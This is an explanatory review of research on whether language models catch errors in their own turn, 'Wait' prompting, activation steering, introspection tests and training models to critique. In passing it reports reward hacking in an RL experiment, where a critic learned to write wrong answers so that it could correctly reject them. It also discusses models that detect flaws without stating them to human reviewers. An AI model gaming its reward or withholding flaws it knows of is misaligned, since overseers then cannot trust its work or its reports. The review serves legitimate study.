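If a model succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when it is in the assistant's turn, its blind spot is 75%.

Tsui used three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a solution into which GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with real mistakes made by a language model. The table gives the average percentage of right answers. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the assistant's turn.

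| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in assistant's turn | Assistant's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It also appeared outside mathematics, with four of the models averaging 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had an average blind spot of 41.4% on the three main datasets. It answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own.

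The average hides large differences between models. When the error was in the assistant's turn, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial mistakes, while Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Similar blind-spot ratios can also have different causes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a blind spot of 97% on GSM8K-SC and 89% on PRM800K-SC. On GSM8K-SC it succeeds 65% of the time when the error is the user's, so it fails to use an ability it has. On PRM800K-SC it succeeds only 18% of the time even when the error is the user's, so most of its failures there may come from not knowing how to solve the problem.

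### Ending a turn or starting one

Moving the error from the assistant's turn to the user's message changes its position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. When "The answer is 3" is in the assistant's turn, the response already looks complete, and the model can end the turn. If the user's message contains the same words, the model has to write a reply, and almost any sensible reply would address the answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and so attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

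A new turn also lets the model solve the problem from scratch. It can reach the right answer without noticing the mistake, so success with the user's error doesn't prove that the model can find that error. The success rate with the user's error also isn't an upper limit on what the model can do. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct succeeded 36% of the time when the error was the user's, but 46% of the time when it was in the assistant's turn and followed by "Wait".

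### Errors the models really made

Planted errors can be much easier for a model to spot than its own natural ones. Tsui also collected wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given to mathematics and factual questions, then showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time.

A blind spot can't be calculated for these errors because the model, by definition, left them uncorrected, so its success rate in the assistant's turn is zero. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of these successes could come from solving the problem again in a different context, without detecting the error.

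Llama 3.1 8B Instruct corrected 65% of the planted school mathematics errors when they were the user's, but only 9.9% of its own errors on a set of problems that included olympiad questions. Leaving out the two hardest sources raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%. For these small models, relabelling their errors as the user's would therefore fix few of them. The 64.5% figure measures how strongly an error's position affects correction, not how many real mistakes a model could have caught.

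### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. Tsui tried it because several reasoning models react to errors this way. For example, after a planted error on GSM8K-SC, 72.5% of the responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, began with "Wait,". "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait" on every dataset.

Part of the effect must come from making the model continue, since a response can't sensibly end with "Wait". The word also makes a correction likely to follow, because people often write "wait" just before they point out a mistake.

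Every answer in these datasets is wrong, which favors any intervention that makes a model change its answer. The results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. This matters because a user doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, and in the earlier tests where models reviewed their own work, changes to right answers could cancel out the corrections.

### Corrections in the training data

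Tsui argues that the blind spot arises because ordinary SFT data contain almost no corrections. He counted words and phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "however" in responses from several datasets. In five sets of ordinary instruction data, including one used for the tuned OLMo 2 models, the median response had none and the response at the 95th percentile had only one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

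These counts probably overstate the difference in how often models correct themselves, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary responses and "however" often has nothing to do with a mistake. But people who write demonstrations usually submit a finished answer without the false starts, so a model that learns from those demonstrations is trained on few examples of an assistant contradicting what it has just written.

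To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than how to solve these problems.

| Dataset | Assistant's turn, before | Assistant's turn, after | User's turn, before | User's turn, after |
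|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6 | 61.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 36.3 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 29.5 |

The model got much better at handling errors in the assistant's turn, but on two of the three datasets it got worse at handling the user's errors, which also makes the blind spot smaller. On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. It would still have fallen to 44% if the success rate for the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, so most of the drop comes from the improvement on errors in the assistant's turn.

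Models with much more training of this kind show the same pattern. Two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning traces had blind spots that were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

These experiments show that adding corrections to the training data reduces the blind spot. They don't show that instruction tuning created it, because Tsui tested no model that had only been pretrained, and such a model might correct its errors just as rarely. The columns labelled "base model" in Tsui's tables list instruction-tuned models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. "Base" there means the model that a reasoning model is compared with.

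### Steering a model's view of who wrote the error

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two turns inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. For each problem $i$, he recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of the error in both versions, and averaged the difference:

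$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{assistant}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right).$$

Because the error is the same in both versions, $d$ should mostly reflect whose turn the error is in. Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. He then left the error in the assistant's turn and subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the activations at layer 13, which moves them towards those for a user's error. The table gives the percentage of right answers when he subtracted $3d$, along with a control that used a random direction of the same size.

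| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 57.6 |

Steering helped in all six cases, although for Qwen on SCLI5 the gain over the random direction wasn't significant. Tsui calculated $d$ from GSM8K-SC alone, but it also helped on the other datasets, so the direction isn't specific to one kind of problem. At this strength, steering closed between 15% and 71% of the gap between the two turns, with the lowest figure for Qwen and the highest for Llama, both on PRM800K-SC.

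With stronger steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if the preceding text were a user's message. This suggests that the direction represents whose turn it is, and that a model starts correcting because it is now replying to someone. The result is weaker evidence that the model represents which ideas are its own.

"Wait" seems to work differently. It greatly increased correction in both models but hardly moved the activations along the role direction (the equivalent of a multiple of 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen). Tsui suggests that its effect comes from pretraining, where the model learned what usually follows such words.

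### Confidence in the assistant's answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer between the user's turn and the assistant's. Their experiment avoids the problem of the finished turn, because the model had to rate the answer in both cases. Confidence was still higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for six instruction-tuned models, using each of the three confidence measures.

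| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

On MMLU, when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, a closed model, was also more confident in answers that appeared in its own turn, by 7.6 to 22.2 points depending on the method.

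Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with their users, should have the opposite effect and make the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model assumes it would only have given an answer it was confident in. A simpler possibility is that the model has learned from its training data that answers in the assistant's turn are usually right, since developers choose good responses as demonstrations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

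The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. But three of every four answers were again wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. Moving the answer therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The researchers don't report whether it also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for finding errors.

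### Correcting errors during pretraining

The closest evidence on base models comes from Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025), which tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,", and let it continue. The six datasets cover school mathematics, code, logic and trivia.

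In the main version, another model wrote the faulty reasoning. For the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a short program, changed the program in one of seven ways, such as altering the last calculation or leaving out a step, and turned it back into prose. In another version, the faulty reasoning was the checkpoint's own earlier attempt.

Six datasets and 40 checkpoints make 240 combinations. The checkpoints corrected at least one planted error in 231 of them, and at least one of their own errors in 154. This is a very low bar, since a checkpoint would count even if it corrected only one of the 8,223 planted errors in one of the mathematics datasets.

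Accuracy on planted errors rose with pretraining compute, with a correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute of 0.70 to 0.84 on each dataset. The models also acknowledged errors openly more often as training went on. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its eventual total, responded to one planted error by noting that 42.6 is not a whole number and starting to solve the problem step by step.

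Progress on the models' own errors was less steady, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.69 for accuracy. The models learned to acknowledge these errors openly more reliably than to fix them, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88 for acknowledgment. But to give every checkpoint of the same size the same questions, the test of a model's own errors used only questions that all of those checkpoints had got wrong. These are the hardest questions for the model, and sometimes there were only about 50 of them, so lower success on them doesn't show that a base model treats its own text differently from anyone else's.

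All the checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so reasoning traces like those developers added late in Olmo 3's base training can't explain the result. Web text does, however, contain many examples of people correcting themselves.

### How much a base model depends on the prompt

Shah and colleagues also tested how much of this correction depends on the word "Wait,". On one of the mathematics datasets, they ended the faulty reasoning with "Wait,", with "Wait, I made a mistake", or with nothing added. Even with nothing added, the models corrected more errors as pretraining went on. They corrected more with "Wait," and the most with "Wait, I made a mistake".

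They found that accuracy with "Wait," closely followed a simple mixture of the other two:

$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\, a_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\, a_{\text{none}}.$$

Here $e$ is how often the model openly acknowledges an error after "Wait,", $a_{\text{mistake}}$ is its accuracy when told there is a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is how often, with nothing added, it reaches the right answer without acknowledging an error. If a checkpoint acknowledges an error 40% of the time, $a_{\text{mistake}}$ is 50%, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is 10%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 26% after "Wait,". On this account, "Wait," helps only when it leads the model to acknowledge an error, and the model is then about as accurate as when it is told there is a mistake.

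Without such a prompt, a base model tends to follow the faulty reasoning to its conclusion. Shah and colleagues gave models faulty reasoning and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the wrong answer it led to and to the right answer. The models consistently assigned the wrong answer a higher probability, though the difference shrank during pretraining and nearly vanished for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints. One would expect this from next-token prediction, because in most documents the conclusion follows from the argument before it, whether or not the argument is sound.

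### Whether tuning suppresses correction

Instruction tuning could suppress base models' tendency to correct errors, or that tendency could already be weak before tuning and stay weak. To find out which, researchers would have to give a model the same errors before and after tuning. Tsui tested only tuned models, and Shah and colleagues tested only pretrained ones, using different errors and prompts.

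The available evidence fits the second possibility better. Base models already tend to continue from an error as if it were right, so tuning can't be the original source of the problem. Both base and tuned models also respond strongly to "Wait", which suggests that tuned models keep what they learned in pretraining about how people correct themselves.

Qwen3 shows most clearly that a tuned model can have the ability to correct its own errors without using it. Its reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. With the mode off, Qwen3 14B succeeded on 11.7% of Tsui's planted errors in the assistant's turn, averaged over the three datasets. With it on, the model succeeded on 84.3%. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the figure to 86.8%. Whether the model corrects itself here depends on the format, much as the chat template affects how varied a tuned model's answers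 are.

Tuning may still suppress correction by teaching the model when to stop. A base model given a wrong answer goes on writing, and may correct the mistake later. Instruction tuning trains the model on many responses that end as soon as they have answered the question. But tuning doesn't inevitably suppress correction, since Llama 4 Scout almost always corrected the trivial errors without being prompted to.

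### Concepts planted in a model's activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) directly compares base and tuned models, although on a different task. It tests whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect a change to their own activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

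Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and never claimed to detect one when none had been added. The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect a concept, but were no more accurate than chance.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same contrast in open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B gave false positives in 42.3% of trials with no injected concept, and its rate of positive answers was about the same when a concept was injected. The instruction-tuned version gave no false positives and detected some of the injected concepts.

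The researchers then tested the checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B to find the stage at which this ability appears. They subtracted the false-claim rate from the detection rate, so a model that can't tell the difference should score about zero. They also trained some versions themselves.

| Model or training | Detection rate minus false claims |
|---|---|
| Developers' SFT model | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO model | +9.8 |
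| SFT model with the researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT model with more SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT model with DPO on reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Base model with DPO and no SFT | +8.4 |

The ability appears with DPO and not with SFT, even when both use the same preferred responses. DPO on any single type of data produced some of the ability, so the contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter more than what the responses are about. But the effect is small. The developers' DPO model detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

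### What preference tuning adds

In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to two groups of features, which are patterns of activation that respond to particular kinds of input. One group, the gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". The other responds to the injected concept and turns the gates down, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

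The paper's abstract describes this circuit as absent in base models, but in the paper's measurements the main gate's response was only "substantially weaker" in the base model. Much of what preference tuning adds may be the habit of answering "No" unless something unusual happens. There is no reason to expect this habit in a base model. According to the prompt, half of the trials include an injected thought, so a base model continuing the transcript could reasonably write "Yes" about half the time, whatever is happening in its activations.

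A model's activations can also contain information that is missing from its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct during one turn of a conversation and asked the model about them in the next. By default, it gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%, but signs of the injection were clear in its later layers and faded just before the output. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when there was no injection. The researchers tested no base models, but one whose answers are no better than chance might still carry a similar signal.

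Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability that preference tuning brings out. Tuned models learn to deny that they have thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection at one injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false claims from zero to 7.3%.

### From injected concepts to errors in text

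Detecting an injected concept is very different from finding an error in text. The injection disturbs the model's activations in a way that normal text doesn't, and the model can notice the disturbance without knowing anything about the subject. A wrong date in an answer causes no such disturbance, so the model has to know the right date or work it out to catch the error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes its setting as highly artificial and leaves open whether the same mechanisms have any role in other tasks.

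The experiments with P(True) showed that base models can often tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the prompt asks for a judgment in a suitable form. This is further evidence that the two tasks differ. If finding errors in text depended on a circuit that appears only with preference tuning, base models shouldn't be able to do this.

One of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whose error it is. He put a random word in the assistant's turn and then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the model's activations before the word. At least some tuned models can therefore use their earlier activations to judge whether they produced a piece of text, rather than accepting everything in the assistant's turn as their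 own. This complicates the results on planted errors, because a planted error lacks the earlier activations that lead to a model's real mistakes.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied real mistakes by having Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge each of its answers. The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers it hadn't written, even plausible ones. As in the earlier verification tests, this difference doesn't prove that the model favors its own work, because its own mistakes are by definition the answers it found most likely.

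The researchers also found a signal in the model's activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. This signal predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.958 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. It also weakly predicted which errors the model would fix (0.614). Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it finishes writing it. The same signal appeared in Qwen2.5 7B, but the study includes no comparison with a base model, so it is unknown whether this evaluation comes from pretraining or from tuning.

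## What models learn when they are trained to critique

Models learn to critique well largely by practicing critique, and general instruction tuning provides only some of that practice. Two instruction-tuned models built from the same base model can differ greatly in how well they find flaws. The evidence comes from experiments that train models to judge answers, explain what is wrong with them, or both.

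### One model that answers, critiques and revises

Much of this work builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned five GPT-3-style base models of varying capability on human demonstrations. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Each model also learned to judge whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful, to describe flaws, and to revise summaries with or without a critique.

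In one example, the passage is about a king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the revised summary did.

The paper calls the original task, here summarizing, the "base task". The term is unrelated to base models, since every model that performs the base task in this study has already been fine-tuned.

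One model was trained on all the tasks, so the same weights write both the summaries and the critiques. A missed flaw therefore cannot be explained by the critic having less knowledge than a separate model that wrote the summary. The training data for summaries included about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 judgments of whether a summary had a flaw, and 42,000 judgments of critiques.

### Help for human reviewers

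Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques were useful by asking people to find flaws in summaries, alone or with eight critiques from the best model. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. The share of model-written summaries in which people found any flaw rose from 54% without critiques to 78% with them.

Reviewers might have been accepting false critiques, so the team also asked labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and to record the flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The labellers considered 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so most of the extra critiques were valid. Many of them were about minor flaws, though, and the task was easy enough that people rarely needed more than ten minutes.

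### Critique training compared with general instruction tuning

Saunders and colleagues also trained a model in the style of InstructGPT from the same base model as their best critic. They asked it for critiques, with and without solved examples in the prompt. People found human-written critiques helpful most often, followed by the critic's and then the InstructGPT-style model's. The researchers still thought the InstructGPT-style model's critiques were surprisingly good, since it had no training on the task.

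General instruction tuning therefore produced a usable critic, and critique training produced a better one. Some of the critique-trained model's lead may come from practice on similar passages and summaries. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show how much general tuning added.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. People found no flaw in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the best models'. The trend was less consistent on simpler tasks whose answers a program could check, and the researchers saw no strong reason to consider it a general law. The five base models also differed in pretraining data, not only in size.

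The largest models could use critiques to improve their summaries, while the smallest could not. But a simpler method may have worked better for the same amount of computation. In that method, the model revised a summary several times without critiques and kept the version it rated least likely to have a flaw.

### Putting three abilities on one scale

A model can write helpful critiques and still leave out flaws it is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing how well a model generates answers, discriminates between them and critiques them. These abilities can't be measured in the same unit, because their outputs are a summary, a probability and a comment.

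Their solution was best-of-N selection. The model writes $N$ answers to a question, each ability is used to choose one, and people rate the chosen answer. For generation, the choice is random. For discrimination, it is the answer with the lowest

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})},$$

where "Yes" means that the answer has a flaw. For critiquing, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious valid critique wins.

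Most of the experiments used two answers. One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beat an answer picked at random from the same two, with a tie counting as half a win. Even a perfect judge scores only 75% on this measure, because the random pick is the chosen answer half the time. For $N$ answers, the maximum is $1 - 1/(2N)$.

Unlike several of the confidence measurements described earlier, this method gives a model no credit for knowing which questions are hard.

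### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Discrimination and critiquing both beat random choice, except on tasks a model couldn't do at all. Which did better depended on the task.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one aspect of a passage | Any flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| Making a logical formula true (3-SAT) | A part of the formula that is still false | Discrimination |
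| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiquing |
| Answering two questions about a passage (RACE) | A wrong answer and the right one | Critiquing |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Critiquing |

For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved their choices, but they still seemed to choose less well than the discriminator. During training, a model that can detect a flaw but doesn't describe it gives human reviewers no reason to mark the answer down.

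However, a gap in favor of discrimination doesn't prove that the model found a particular flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator could recognize a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. Even a correct guess would give the model nothing specific to criticize.

The gaps in favor of critiquing also need careful interpretation, because a program checks the critiques but doesn't help the discriminator. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. If it proposes that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the program confirms this. If it proposes a false correction, the program rejects it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that models would do better at discrimination than at critiquing on these tasks if they had to judge their own critiques, but the researchers didn't test this.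 Writing a critique may also help a model judge an answer better, as other written reasoning does.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI later applied the idea to code, this time with reinforcement learning. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Knowing what the critiques should have found made it easier to compare them consistently. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

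CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On errors ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and also preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

The comparison with ChatGPT is the more informative one because both models started from the same checkpoint. The researchers estimated that ordinary ChatGPT training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, and the test closely resembled CriticGPT's training data. On natural errors, a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure described below could be less thorough than ChatGPT, because it had learned to ignore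 some types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

ChatGPT had also received much more fine-tuning than CriticGPT. For a fairer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on less of its usual data, with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. On natural errors, CriticGPT was more thorough than this version and made fewer false claims. Both were instruction-tuned models from the same starting point, so the difference came mainly from what they had been trained to do. Knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is therefore not enough to predict how well it critiques.

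Critics trained only on comparisons between critiques of unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors with no known bug to look for often disagreed about which critique was better.

Critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also invented more bugs. To control this trade-off, the researchers chose from 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and adjusted how strongly they favored longer ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but more than people did. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT invented fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone.

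CriticGPT's skill at finding errors carried over to other tasks to some extent. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critics did not significantly help people choose between correct and incorrect solutions to hard programming-contest problems.

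McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between discrimination and critiquing. They trained separate models, called discriminators, to tell whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Critics can therefore find bugs that a discriminator misses. The two tasks also differ in that a critic can mention several possible problems, while a discriminator has to commit to one judgment.

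### Teaching base models with critiques

Other researchers have trained base models on critiques without first teaching them to answer requests. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers taken from the web and cleaned up by language models. More than half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the base models learned to produce the critique from the question and answer. The table compares average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after this training and after SFT on answers.

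| Training data | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques helped all three models most, even though none of these tests involves writing one. The critiques may have taught the models facts and methods. For example, one critique of an answer about cell division includes the fact that meiosis, not mitosis, produces eggs and sperm. But GPT-4o's own answers also contain correct information, and training on them helped less, so this can't be the whole explanation. Length doesn't explain the difference either, since the Qwen2.5-Math model still scored 55.2 when trained on shorter critiques.

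The benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, and a model can improve at that without becoming a reliable critic. When the Qwen2.5-Math model checked its own answers and tried again if it found a mistake, its accuracy usually fell. On MATH, at a temperature of 0.1, it scored 78.8% when it only answered and 77.9% when it critiqued each answer separately, with up to eight attempts. In one problem about pairing any of four bowls with any of four glasses, the model approved an answer of 1 pairing. Another time, it reached the correct answer of 16 and rejected it.

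Errors in the critiques may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also fine-tunes models on critiques, but then uses reinforcement learning to make the critiques more accurate.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a model to critique without a teacher's critiques if a program can check whether answers are right. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, did this with Qwen2.5 base models. The models first needed a short round of SFT on 1,339 critiques from GPT-5 because they often failed to end a critique with a verdict in the required format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct answers, correct verdicts or both.

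| Reward | Answering, 1.5B | Answering, 3B | Answering, 7B | Verdicts, 1.5B | Verdicts, 3B | Verdicts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 7.1 | 13.3 | 41.6 | – | – | – |
| Verdicts only | 13.3 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 57.0 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| Answers only | 31.7 | 40.4 | 56.7 | – | – | – |
| Both | 33.9 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 78.6 |

The figures are percentages correct, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Half the answers in the verdict test were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. By that standard, the smallest model barely learned to judge. Training on both answering and judging did best at every size. But the verdict scores for models trained only to answer are missing, so it is unclear how much that training alone would have improved their judging.

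The balance between right and wrong answers matters during training as well. Early on, only about 10% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were right, so it could have earned most of the reward by calling every answer wrong. To prevent this, the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to each question. Verdict accuracy was 78.6% with these balanced answers and 74.9% with randomly chosen ones.

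When the model was rewarded only for its verdicts and the training used its latest answers, it learned another shortcut, writing wrong answers, which is easy, and correctly labelling them as wrong. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this, and Yang and colleagues did so for the verdict-only results in the table.

They could also make a critic stricter by changing the rewards. Suppose the model earns 0.6 for correctly approving an answer and 0.8 for correctly rejecting one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, rejecting it earns more on average when

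$$0.8(1-p) > 0.6p, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 0.57.$$

With equal rewards, the cut-off would be 0.5. As expected, the model trained with unequal rewards was stricter, and a larger share of the answers it approved were right. A critic's strictness therefore depends partly on how its developers set the rewards, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Practice at answering and practice at checking

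*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* includes the missing comparison, although its models were already instruction-tuned. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models either to solve math problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested how accurately each model judged another model's solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to verify |
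|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on answers did not make the smallest model better at judging answers, and it made the 3B model worse. The researchers conclude that models do not get correspondingly better at verification as they get better at answering. But at 7B, training on answers produced most of the gain that training on verification did, so the conclusion may not hold for larger models.

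In the other direction, training to verify clearly carried over to answering. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained to verify averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, while those trained to answer averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The 7B model trained to verify also used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to answer. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the 7B model's score to 40.3%.

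This is a much better result for verification than Yang and colleagues found, since their verdict-only models fell well short of those trained on answers. Starting from base models doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also reached only 43.4% with verdicts alone, compared with 53.8% with answers alone. The choice of training answers may matter. The self-verification study kept collecting new answers as the model changed and dropped questions on which every answer was wrong, which could have blocked the shortcut of writing bad answers in order to reject them.

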